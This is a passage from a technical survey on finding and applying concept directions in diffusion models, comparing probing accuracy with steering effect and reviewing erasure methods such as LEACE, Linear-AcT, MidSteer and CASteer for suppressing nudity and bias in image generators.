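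This is good evidence that the model uses these activations. The intervention was compared with no intervention, not with a random change of the same size, but a random change would be unlikely to move an object to a place chosen in advance. The result is weaker evidence that the model uses the classifier's exact direction. At each position, the gradient lies along the classifier's normal vector, but the Adam optimiser rescales the change to each activation separately, so the final change did not lie exactly along that vector.

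Classifiers read the foreground most accurately in the late steps, but Chen and colleagues found that interventions there could not effectively move the object. A researcher who chose the timestep by classifier accuracy alone could therefore pick one at which steering fails.

### A random-noise control for 3D structure

Doğan, Leuze and Schöttl (2026), in *Geometry Without Coordinates*, looked for three-dimensional structure in a model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model receives laser distance measurements from a car and generates depth maps, object outlines or maps of object types. They projected the U-Net's features back onto the measured 3D points and trained a linear classifier to label each point from those features, without its coordinates.

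The best classifiers reached a mean intersection over union of about 23% (the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes). As a control, replacing the features with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread in each channel lowered the score to about 3.5%. In the downsampling half of the U-Net, classifiers for object types scored highest on features from the shallowest level (23%) and lowest on those from the deepest (14%).

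The noise control shows that the classifier's score did not come from the way the features were projected onto the points. It doesn't show how much of the structure the network learned, because the laser measurements already contain 3D information and even a network with random weights might pass some of it on. Chen and colleagues' control addresses that problem. Doğan and colleagues also trained their model only once, on one collection of driving scenes. They did not change the features to see whether the output would change, so their result shows that a classifier can read the structure but not whether the model uses it.

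### Information from the prompt

In text-to-image models, some of what a classifier reads may come directly from the text. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, prompted Stable Diffusion with 1,000 nouns, such as "bear". They used linear regressions to predict human ratings of each noun on 229 attributes, such as how dangerous or heavy the object is. The regressions used activations from the CLIP text encoder and from the bottleneck and output of the U-Net at each of 50 steps.

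At the U-Net's final output, 99.74% of the regressions predicted the human ratings better than chance, as judged by shuffling the ratings. But the ratings were easiest to predict from the last layers of the text encoder, before any denoising. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and the diffusion process turns it into a picture. When prompts supply the labels, a classifier trained on images from "a nude person" and "a clothed person" may therefore learn to recognise traces of the words, and this could not be detected from its accuracy.

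One way to avoid this problem is to leave the concept out of the prompt. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate classifier to label the gender, age and race of the people shown. They then trained logistic regressions at each layer and timestep on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over positions. The regressions were more accurate on self-attention layers than on cross-attention layers, and accuracy peaked near the middle of the network.

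They steered with the normal vectors of these classifiers in two to four of the best self-attention layers. The distance from a balanced mix of men and women fell from 0.56 to 0.09, and FID hardly changed (from 120.1 to 122.1). For race, the distance fell only from 0.56 to 0.27. In this case, directions that a classifier can read changed the image as predicted, even though the prompt had not mentioned the attribute.

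### Object classes in real and generated images

A classifier can learn from activations recorded during generation or from activations recorded as the model processes real images with added noise. The two sources differ most at high noise. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, compared the two sources in a diffusion model trained without labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". For each block of the U-Net and each noise level, they trained a ten-way linear classifier on 8,000 activations and tested it on another 2,000. They used an image classifier to label the generated images.

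During generation, a classifier could already predict the final class from the activations at high noise. With noised real images, its accuracy at high noise was close to the 10% expected from guessing, and it rose above 80% only near the end of the process. The results differed because generation was deterministic, so the starting noise already determined the final picture. The noise added to a real photograph is unrelated to its content and hides it.

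Recording generated images is expensive for rare concepts, so Wang and colleagues learned their directions from real images at low noise. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, fits a possibly curved function $f$ that separates the target class from the rest. At each example's activations $h_i$, the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$ points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. The method combines the gradients in a matrix:

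$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

It then fits $f$ again with a distance measure that gives more weight to the directions that matter most in $M$, and repeats this several times. The leading eigenvectors of the final matrix, with their signs matched to the labels, give the concept direction. If $f$ were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and the result would be the classifier's normal vector.

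A simplified calculation suggests why a direction learned at one noise level also works at others. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the best direction at noise-to-signal ratio $\sigma$ follows the ridge-regression formula, with $\sigma^2$ as the penalty. More noise turns this direction towards the difference between the class means, but the change is small if the relevant variances are similar. In the real activations, directions from low and intermediate noise agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with those from high noise. Wang and colleagues therefore added a separate correction to the image itself at high noise, based on the target class's average and main variations.

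With both parts, the method produced images of the requested class 96.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method that follows the gradient of an image classifier at every step. Activation steering alone reached 94.8%. Scoring the full method with other image classifiers gave 96.5% and 97.2%, so the result did not depend on the choice of classifier.

A layer where a classifier can easily read the class can still be a poor place to steer. The class was most readable in the 4 × 4 bottleneck and the neighbouring 8 × 8 blocks, but steering in the bottleneck produced the requested class only 47.4% of the time. The same method reached 97.9% in the last 8 × 8 block before the bottleneck and 95.4% in an 8 × 8 block after it. Wang and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry unchanged features around the bottleneck, whereas a shift made just before it also enters those connections.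 They suggest that the bottleneck's small grid may also contribute. They did steer successfully in the 8 × 8 bottleneck of a portrait model.

Accuracy also depended on which steps received the shift. With activation steering alone, shifts in the second half of the 100 steps gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 24.2% for shifts in the first half. Shifts in only the last few steps, near the noise level used to learn the direction, gave 13.4%, barely better than guessing. This is partly because so few steps received a shift, but it shows that applying a direction only near the noise level best for learning it is not always enough.

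### Concepts and correlated cues

A direction can have a real effect and still represent the wrong concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied this problem in ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained CAVs for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148, but this is easy with far more activations than images, so it doesn't show that the vectors are good. Average accuracy on new images was 81%.

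To find out how much of this accuracy came from the objects themselves, they trained new classifiers on images that didn't contain the objects. For "horse", they collected horse-free images that the original classifier had labeled as containing horses. Many of these might show pastures. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish these images from ordinary horse-free images. Across the 148 concepts, the new classifiers detected the real object with 74% accuracy, only seven percentage points less than the originals. The original and new vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

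Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three tests of whether a CAV matches its concept:

- Hard accuracy measures performance after the background of each test image has been swapped for a random one. The ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%, and the mean difference fell from 80% to 54%.
- The segmentation score gives the share of the positive evidence that lies inside the object's outline. It was 16% for the ordinary classifiers and 14% for the mean difference.
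- Augmentation robustness measures how little a CAV responds to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour or replacing its background.

Classifiers trained with outlines of the objects did better on all three tests, with a hard accuracy of 59% and a segmentation score of 23%, but their ordinary accuracy was only 63%. Using the same weights at every position also helped. For "building", the classifier then relied less on the upper corners of the picture, where there is often sky.

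A pasted background can look unnatural, which may account for some of the drop in hard accuracy. Even a random direction would score close to 1 on robustness, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. A high robustness score therefore doesn't confirm that a CAV is good, although a low score can reveal a bad one.

These experiments concern an image classifier, so they don't show what the same vectors would do to a generated picture. But the problem comes from the labelled images, so it would also affect a diffusion model's classifier. If most of the nude images in a training set show bedrooms, the resulting direction may partly represent bedrooms. Steering against it could remove beds from harmless pictures and fail to remove nudity from beach scenes.

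### Detection and steering in language models

The largest direct comparison of detection and steering comes from language models. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) computed directions for 500 concepts in each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. To measure steering, they had another language model rate each response on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

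| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three methods were statistically tied on detection, but their steering scores differed by a factor of more than five. ReFT-r1, the best of them, learns one vector for both tasks, so its training takes into account how the shift changes the text. The sparse autoencoder was much worse than the linear classifier at detection but better at steering. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features by their detection score, detection rose to 0.917 and steering fell slightly to 0.157. They chose the best steering strength separately for each method and concept, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the differences.

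More recent work has found the same gap. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a linear classifier in a Llama model separated two kinds of heading perfectly, but shifting activations along the classifier's normal vector reduced average tool use only to 1.24. A mean-difference shift of the same length reduced it to 0.24. A random shift left it at 1.68. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a classifier's confidence on a medical question and the effect of steering on the answer.

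The general conclusion carries over to diffusion models, because the argument about unused directions doesn't depend on text. The ranking of methods may not carry over, because the best direction depends on which activations the later layers respond to, and diffusion models have denoising steps and a grid of image positions that language models lack. Wang and colleagues compared their learned direction with the mean difference for one dog breed, the kuvasz. The learned direction produced the breed in 30.5% of images and the mean difference in 6.2%, mostly in similar standing poses, which is the opposite of what a reader of AxBench might expect. This shows that the mean difference isn't always better, though one breed is not enough to settle which method is better for images.

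### Tests for a direction

A direction should at least predict a concept in held-out images before anyone calls it the model's own representation of that concept. Those images should break likely correlations, such as the one between nudity and bedrooms, by including nudity outdoors and clothed people in bedrooms. Training the classifier on shuffled labels gives a baseline for chance accuracy, and training it on activations from a network with random weights shows how much of the information was already in the input.

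The direction should also have a stronger and more specific effect than random directions of the same length, applied at the same layers and timesteps. This control is especially important for suppression because a large random shift can ruin an image, as Haas and colleagues found, and a nudity detector will find fewer body parts in a ruined image. The comparison needs more than one random direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction changed how often a language model produced the target type of event by 7 to 8 percentage points. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random shifts moved some models towards English, so a direction's effect has to be compared with how sensitive the model is to disturbance in general.

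Finally, the shift should change the image in a way the researcher specified in advance, as when Chen and colleagues chose where an object would move. For a concept such as a smile, the same starting noise should give a weaker smile with a negative shift and a stronger one with a positive shift, while the person's age and the background stay the same. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports a check of this kind for models that answer questions about images, comparing their answers about unrelated attributes before and after steering. When the target was an attribute of an object, steering along a trained linear classifier's direction changed the object's name about four times as often as the paper's own method did.

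## Ways of moving a representation along a direction

A direction that passes these tests still doesn't determine how far to move the activations, or whether every image should get the same shift. Let $c$ be an activation vector, such as a layer's output at one position (or patch) of the image, and let $f$ be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The score of $c$ is the dot product $f\cdot c$, which measures how far $c$ extends along $f$.

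Two patches are enough to compare the operations. Let $f=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Patch A has activations $(2,\,1)$, which give a score of 2, so it probably shows part of the concept. Patch B has activations $(-1,\,-0.5)$, which give a score of −1, so it probably doesn't.

### Subtracting a fixed amount

The simplest operation subtracts the same multiple of the direction everywhere:

$$c' = c - \alpha f$$

With $\alpha=1.5$, patch A becomes $(1.1,\,-0.2)$ and still has a score of 0.5, while patch B becomes $(-1.9,\,-1.7)$ with a score of −2.5. The shift is too small to remove the concept from patch A, and it moves patch B, which doesn't contain the concept, far from its original value. A larger $\alpha$ would remove the concept from patch A but move patch B even further.

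*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) tested this fixed shift in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with mean-difference directions. For prompts about the cartoon dog Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell only from 78.5 to 76.3 with $\alpha=1$ and to 72.7 with $\alpha=2$. Subtracting an amount proportional to each patch's score instead lowered it to 45.8. A fixed shift of 2 against nudity also raised the FID for ordinary captions from 14.0 to 55.3, while the proportional version gave 13.3.

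### Removing the projection

The proportional version subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along the direction:

$$c' = c - b\,(f\cdot c)\,f$$

With $b=1$, patch A becomes $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ and patch B becomes $(-0.4,\,0.3)$. Both now score 0, and their components perpendicular to $f$ are unchanged. The operation multiplies $c$ by the matrix $I-b\,ff^{\top}$. If the layer ends by multiplying by a weight matrix, one can combine the two matrices in advance, and steering then requires no extra computation. Combining them edits the weights but produces the same images.

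The weakness of this operation is that a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean the concept is absent. Patch B started at −1, so the projection moved it towards the concept. If images with the concept scored 10 on average and images without it scored 6, a projection would move both groups to 0, a score that neither normally has. Measuring scores relative to the average of the images without the concept would avoid this.

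Gaintseva and colleagues also limit the removal to positive scores:

$$c' = c - b\,\max(f\cdot c,\,0)\,f$$

Patch A changes as before and patch B stays the same. In their example from SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, the patches that formed Snoopy had high scores, while all patches in pictures of a real dog or Pikachu had low scores. But this version still treats 0 as the boundary, so it alters a harmless patch with a positive score and misses a patch that shows the concept but has a negative score. It also can't be combined with the weight matrix, because taking a maximum is not a linear operation.

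### Removing more than the projection

The operation multiplies the score by $1-b$, so when $b$ is greater than 1, it removes more than the whole projection and the score changes sign. At $b=2$ it reflects the activation vector to the opposite side, which preserves the vector's length. Gaintseva and colleagues chose $b=2$ for this reason. They add that it preserves all the information perpendicular to the direction, as does any other value of $b$.

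| Operation | Score of patch A | Score of patch B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | −1 |
| Fixed shift, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Projection, $b=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Projection, $b=2$ | −2 | 1 |
| Positive scores only, $b=1$ | 0 | −1 |
| Positive scores only, $b=2$ | −2 | −1 |

Reflection can add the concept to a patch that didn't have it, such as patch B, whose score would rise to 3 at $b=4$. Gaintseva and colleagues saw signs of this in SANA, a text-to-image transformer. NudeNet detected 91 exposed body parts without steering, 20 at $b=1$, 9 at $b=2$ and 21 at $b=4$. When they limited removal to positive scores, the counts for the same values of $b$ were 17, 2 and 2. The counts are small, but they fit the explanation by Gaintseva and colleagues that steering had added nudity to patches with negative scores.

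Strong removal can also damage unrelated images. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, setting $b=4$ raised the FID to 51.1 without the limit and to 36.5 with it. The FID hardly changed in SDXL and SANA, so the safe range of $b$ depends on the model.

### Removal in the two-feature example

So far the direction itself has been taken for granted. In the earlier example with activations $(s+n,\;n)$, where $s$ is the concept and $n$ unrelated noise, the classifier's normal vector is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The score is $s/\sqrt2$, and removing the projection gives

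$$(s+n,\;n)-\left(\tfrac{s}{2},\;-\tfrac{s}{2}\right)=\left(\tfrac{s}{2}+n,\;\tfrac{s}{2}+n\right)$$

This moves half of the concept from the first feature to the second, which had contained none. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, a new classifier could still identify the concept in 69% of cases. If the later layers build a smile from the first feature, half of the smile remains. Setting $b=2$ doesn't solve the problem, because the activations become $(n,\;s+n)$ and a classifier can again read the whole concept, now from the second feature.

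Projecting out the mean difference, which points along $(1,0)$, leaves $(0,\;n)$, which contains no trace of the concept. A classifier's normal vector can therefore be the wrong vector to subtract, and anyone using one to suppress a concept should first convert it into a pattern. For fixed shifts, too, the research group EleutherAI found the mean difference to be worst-case optimal, meaning that no other direction has a better guaranteed effect.

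Another possible remedy is to train a new classifier on what remains, project out its normal vector and repeat. In the example, the second round leaves $(0,0)$, which removes the concept but also the unrelated information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried this on the language model BERT, with parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb" as the concept. After 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. Their own method removed 17 dimensions.

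### LEACE and its guarantee

That method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept if and only if the average activation vector is the same in every class. EleutherAI explains that for a concept that is either present or absent, removing the difference between the two averages is necessary and sufficient. Of the affine maps that do this, LEACE changes the activations least, in mean squared distance.

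Let $\mu$ be the average of all the activations, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix and $\delta$ the mean difference. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the map for a single concept simplifies to

$$r(a)=a-\frac{w^{\top}(a-\mu)}{w^{\top}\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The vector $w$ has the same direction as the weights of the best linear classifier under the Gaussian assumptions described earlier. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the filter $w$ and subtracts it along the pattern $\delta$. In the two-feature example, $w$ points along $(1,-1)$ and $\delta=(2,0)$, so the map subtracts $(s,\,0)$ and leaves $(n,\,n)$. The ordinary projection left $(0,\,n)$, which also erased the noise from the first feature. The average squared change was 2 for the projection and 1 for LEACE. If $n$ represented the lighting in the picture, the projection could alter the lighting as well as the concept.

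Experiments on language models support this point. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input of every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A similar method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, presumably because it destroyed more unrelated information. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.69.

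The guarantee has several limits:

- **Other ways of reading the concept.** It covers linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. Suppose that every image without the concept has a score of 0, and that images with it have a score of 3 in a quarter of cases and −1 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression finds nothing, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies 87.5% correctly if the classes are equally common. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, equal means don't make every linear score uninformative when AUROC is the measure. A diffusion model's later layers are nonlinear and might use such differences.
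- **Other layers.** Cross-attention can bring the concept back from the prompt, and skip connections can carry it around the edited layer. Maps fitted separately to each layer of the unedited model may also fail when applied together, since each edit changes the input to the next layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit them in order, recording each layer's activations only after editing the layers before it.
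- **Other data.** The class means are equal for the distribution used to fit the map. Unusual prompts may produce activations with different means.

The guarantee also concerns activations, not images. An image can still show a concept that no linear classifier can read at the edited layer.

### Matching the spread of the activations

One can also map activations with the concept onto the values they would have without it, instead of erasing the concept. Shifting the mean isn't enough if activations with and without the concept have different spreads. Suppose one activation takes the values 4, 6 and 8 in images with the concept and 1, 2 and 3 in images without it. Subtracting the difference in means, which is 4, gives 0, 2 and 4, so the lowest and highest values fall outside the normal range of 1 to 3.

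Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a separate line for each activation:

$$T(a)=\omega a+\beta$$

Their method, Linear-AcT, sorts the values in each group, pairs them by rank and fits the line by least squares. In the example, $\omega=0.5$ and $\beta=-1$, which gives exactly 1, 2 and 3. The user sets a strength $\lambda$ between 0 (no change) and 1 (the full map):

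$$a'=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,T(a)$$

When removing a concept, Linear-AcT changes only activation values within the range observed for images with the concept, because its fitted line is unreliable outside that range.

In the two-feature example, the spreads are equal, so the map subtracts 2 from the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. An activation vector of $(1+n,\;n)$ becomes $(-1+n,\;n)$, as if the concept had been absent. But if an image never had the concept, its first feature also moves, from $-1+n$ to $-3+n$, when the value falls within the permitted range. Linear-AcT can also miss changes in how activations vary together, since it maps each activation separately. Its linear map fits poorly if the values form several clusters.

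Rodríguez and colleagues removed a pink elephant, a white bear and a gorilla from SDXL and Flux images whose prompts explicitly excluded them. Linear-AcT removed the concepts more effectively than shifts along a classifier's normal vector, which worked only at strengths that destroyed the image's content. This agrees with the two-feature example, but the methods also set the strength differently, so the choice of vector may not explain the whole difference.

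### Replacing one concept with another

Reflection can replace a horse with a motorcycle if $f$ points from "motorcycle" to "horse". The drawback is that it also turns motorcycles into horses. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, derive an affine map that works in one direction only. Let $\sigma_1$ hold the covariances between the activations and the label "horse", and $\sigma_2$ those with "motorcycle". For one pair of concepts, and with $\Sigma$ invertible, their formula simplifies to

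$$r(a)=a+\frac{\sigma_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}{\sigma_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\sigma_1}\,(\sigma_2-\sigma_1)$$

The fraction measures how much "horse" the activations contain, and the map replaces that amount with "motorcycle". If $\mu=0$, $\Sigma=I$, $\sigma_1=(1,0)$ and $\sigma_2=(0,1)$, the map moves a horse activation at $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and leaves a motorcycle activation at $(0,2)$ unchanged. Setting $\sigma_2=0$ gives LEACE. The same paper proves that LEACE reduces to ordinary projection along the mean difference when the activations have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations.

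MidSteer, reflection and a reflecting version of LEACE all turned horses into motorcycles about equally well in SDXL. But on prompts that asked for a motorcycle, the CLIP score for "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with reflection and to 53.3 with the LEACE version, while it stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. The test probably overstates MidSteer's advantage, because reflection was not limited to positive scores along the concept direction, a restriction that *CASteer* had proposed for one-way replacement.

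MidSteer fails if the source concept is not linearly represented at the chosen layer, because the denominator is then zero. It also needs a good estimate of $\Sigma$, and the experiments used 50,000 samples to estimate it.

### Which layers to change

All these operations can be applied to a U-Net's cross-attention outputs as well as to its bottleneck. Gaintseva and colleagues argue that steering the cross-attention outputs is at least as flexible as steering the prompt's embedding. The effect of any small change to the embedding on these outputs can be produced by changing them directly, but some changes to the outputs can't be produced by changing the embedding. This flexibility doesn't guarantee that a particular direction is better.

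They steered every cross-attention layer, because steering just one had a negligible effect in their example of an angry face in SDXL. The other layers presumably kept supplying the concept from the prompt. Steering only the last 36 layers was enough to remove the style of Van Gogh, and it changed other artists' styles less than steering every layer did. It was not enough for Snoopy, whose CLIP score fell from 74.3 to 57.2, compared with 48.7 when all the layers were steered. Styles may depend more on late layers than a character's shape does.

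Gaintseva and colleagues also report that steering outside cross-attention produced completely unnatural images. But Zaleska and colleagues steered self-attention layers successfully, so the outcome probably depends on the directions and strengths used.

In a diffusion transformer such as Flux, one can shift the activations of the text tokens (often called the text stream) or the image tokens. Shifting the text stream changes what every part of the image can take from the prompt, while shifts to the image tokens can differ from patch to patch. Rodríguez and colleagues changed the outputs of most of Flux's residual layers, which add their output to their input.

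### Which timesteps and patches to change

BoundaryDiffusion makes one edit at a single timestep, while Haas and colleagues add a shift at every timestep. A single edit takes less compute, but the remaining steps can partly undo it. Repeated edits have more influence, but their errors can accumulate. CASteer uses a separate direction for each timestep in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For SDXL and SANA, it takes one direction per layer from a version of the model that generates images in a single step, and uses that direction at every timestep.

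*CASteer* averages the activations over all patches to find a direction, but applies the direction to each patch separately. The amount removed depends on the patch's score, so the face of a cartoon character can change more than the background, whereas a fixed shift moves the activations of both by the same amount.

### Adjusting the strength to the input

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) uses a separate classifier to decide how strongly to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, write the result as

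$$c'=(1-h(c))\,c+h(c)\,T(c)$$

where $T$ is any steering operation and $h(c)$ is the probability, according to a logistic regression fitted for that layer, that the activations come from an input with the concept. If $T$ subtracts $1.5f$, a patch with $h=0.9$ moves by 1.35 and one with $h=0.05$ by only 0.075. The classifier determines the amount and can leave the choice of direction to the mean difference, which avoids the problem in the two-feature example.

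Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on DMD2, a model that generates an image in one step. They tried to blur only the images that showed a chosen object, such as a banana or a castle. They trained on 32 prompts with each object and 32 unrelated ones, and tested on 16 of each. Steering with the mean difference alone blurred both groups equally. Steering with DSAS blurred the images with the object much more than the others.

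However, DSAS usually blurred parts of the image beyond the object. One likely reason is that the classifier was trained on activations averaged over whole images, while DSAS applied it to individual positions. The test also measured blurring rather than removal, and because it used a one-step model, it can't show whether the classifier would work during the noisy early steps of a longer process. If the classifier can't detect the concept, its output stays near 0.5, and every image receives about half of the shift.

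### Large shifts and random directions

If a shift is too large, the later layers receive activations unlike any from training, and the image may become distorted, lose the content of the prompt or turn into noise. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, can make this worse. Adding a perpendicular shift of length 30 to an activation vector of length 10 gives a vector of length about 31.6, and scaling that back to 10 shrinks the original content to about a third.

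Haas and colleagues compared principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, with random directions of the same length to separate the effect of a direction from the damage that any large shift can do. They recorded h-space activations from randomly generated faces and computed the components separately at each timestep. They then applied the two leading components and the random directions at all timesteps.

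Shifts along the principal components changed recognisable attributes such as pose and gender. Shifts along random directions changed the image only slightly at small scales and quickly damaged it at larger ones. The edits therefore depended on the direction of the shift as well as its length.

The comparison was not entirely even, though, because shifts of equal length don't always produce equally unusual activations. Activations vary much more along the leading principal components than along a typical random direction, so a long shift along a leading component can stay within their normal range while a random shift of the same length can take them far outside it. A stricter control would also match the shifts by the number of standard deviations they cover. The evidence consists of example pictures, and Haas and colleagues did not use this control to test whether a classifier's normal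 vector removes a concept.

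## Suppressing concepts in text-to-image models

Suppression has to remove the concept, preserve other content and maintain image quality, and researchers can measure all three. To measure removal, they check whether detectors find the concept in fewer images, or whether the CLIP score between the images and the concept's name falls. Preserving other content means that a model that no longer draws Snoopy should still draw Mickey Mouse and ordinary dogs. Most papers check image quality with FID and CLIP scores for captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. These requirements conflict if the model doesn't keep its concepts separate. Xie and colleagues note that suppression methods typically assume the concepts are at least partly separate.

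NudeNet's counts include exposed bellies, armpits and feet, which made up 342 of the 646 detections in the I2P results that Gaintseva and colleagues report for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, also covers violence, hate and similar content. Papers often count an image as inappropriate if either detector flags it.

### How the systems find their directions

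Most recent systems find the direction without training a classifier, commonly by taking the mean difference. CASteer (Gaintseva and colleagues) uses this approach, as does *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026), which applies it to diffusion transformers and trains a linear SVM only to adjust the strength. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) instead optimises a vector in h-space. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE), which computes a whole subspace of activations and builds its removal into the weights.

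| System | Direction | Where it acts | Data for one concept | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-space vector | Optimised | U-Net bottleneck | 1,000 generated images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| CASteer | Mean difference | All cross-attention outputs | 50 or 210 prompt pairs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| CASE | Subspace | Cross-attention weights | 6 prompts with the concept, 54 without (50 and 0 for nudity) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
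| SHIFT | Mean difference | Text stream of 19 blocks | 20 or 135 prompt pairs | Flux.1 |

The main results, except those for SHIFT, come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. These U-Net models from 2022 have about a billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for Flux.1.

*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* uses the weights of linear classifiers for instruments, vocals and genres as CAVs to suppress these concepts in the music diffusion model Stable Audio Open. Steering had the strongest effect in early layers, and evaluation with a separate audio-language model confirmed that it had suppressed the concepts.

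### An optimised vector in h-space

Li and colleagues learn a concept from the model's own images. To find a vector for "female", they generate 1,000 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman" and add noise to them. The frozen model then has to predict this noise from the prompt "a photo of a person", which leaves out the gender. Training can change only a vector $c$, which they add to the h-space activations at every timestep. Over 10,000 steps it minimises

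$$\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,y^-,\,c)\rVert^2$$

where $y^-$ is the prompt without the concept. The predictions improve only if $c$ supplies what the prompt left out, so $c$ comes to represent "female". Unlike a classifier's normal vector, it depends on how the later layers respond to the shift.

Li and colleagues found that adding a learned "anti-sexual" vector suppressed sexual content more effectively than subtracting a learned "sexual" vector. To learn the "anti-sexual" vector, they generated images from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, which is text that the sampler moves away from. They then fitted the vector to these images using the same prompt without the negative one. Their result qualifies the earlier finding in h-space that a negative multiple reverses an edit. Similarly, with mean-difference directions in diffusion transformers, adding a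 concept works more reliably than subtracting it, perhaps because the prompt keeps supplying the concept.

They tested the vectors on I2P, generating five images for each of its 4,703 prompts. They also combined the vectors with two existing methods. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) moves the noise predictions away from inappropriate text during generation, and Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the weights to avoid a concept. The table gives the share of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged.

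| Method | All prompts | Sexual | Violence | Shocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 41% | 38% | 44% | 51% |
| With h-space vectors | 27% | 22% | 30% | 36% |
| SLD | 20% | 15% | 21% | 32% |
| SLD with h-space vectors | 16% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| ESD | 32% | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| ESD with h-space vectors | 27% | 13% | 30% | 41% |

Used alone, the vectors were less effective than SLD, but adding them to either existing method improved its overall result. Quality fell slightly on COCO captions, where FID rose from 14.1 to 16.0 and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 31.0. With the vectors alone, more than a quarter of the images were still inappropriate. One reason could be that some content bypasses the bottleneck through the skip connections, although the experiment doesn't test this.

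Abstract concepts were harder to suppress. A single vector for "safety" was difficult to optimise, and vectors for broad categories such as hate, which can look very different from one image to the next, lowered image quality more. The final system therefore used only the vectors against sexual and violent content. These vectors also reduced the share of sexual images from 43% to 26% for prompts with phrases such as "without sexual content".

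The same kind of vector can balance an attribute across many images. Li and colleagues added a "male" or a "female" vector with equal probability to images of 36 professions. They measured the remaining imbalance with the deviation ratio

$$\Delta=\max_k\frac{|N_k/N-1/C|}{1-1/C}$$

where $N_k$ of the $N$ images show group $k$ and $C$ is the number of groups. The ratio is 0 for a perfect balance and 1 if all the images show the same group. For two genders, a split of 84% to 16% gives 0.68.

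The vectors lowered the gender ratio, averaged over the professions, from 0.68 to 0.17. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits the cross-attention weights with a formula, reached 0.22. Adding the word "successful" to the prompts widened the gap between the methods, with ratios of 0.23 for the vectors and 0.52 for UCE. UCE has to correct each profession separately, while the vectors came from prompts about a "person" and worked for all of them. For race, the two methods were about equal on the ordinary prompts (0.23 and 0.21). CLIP assigned the gender and race labels, so its errors affect these figures.

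### Mean differences at the cross-attention outputs

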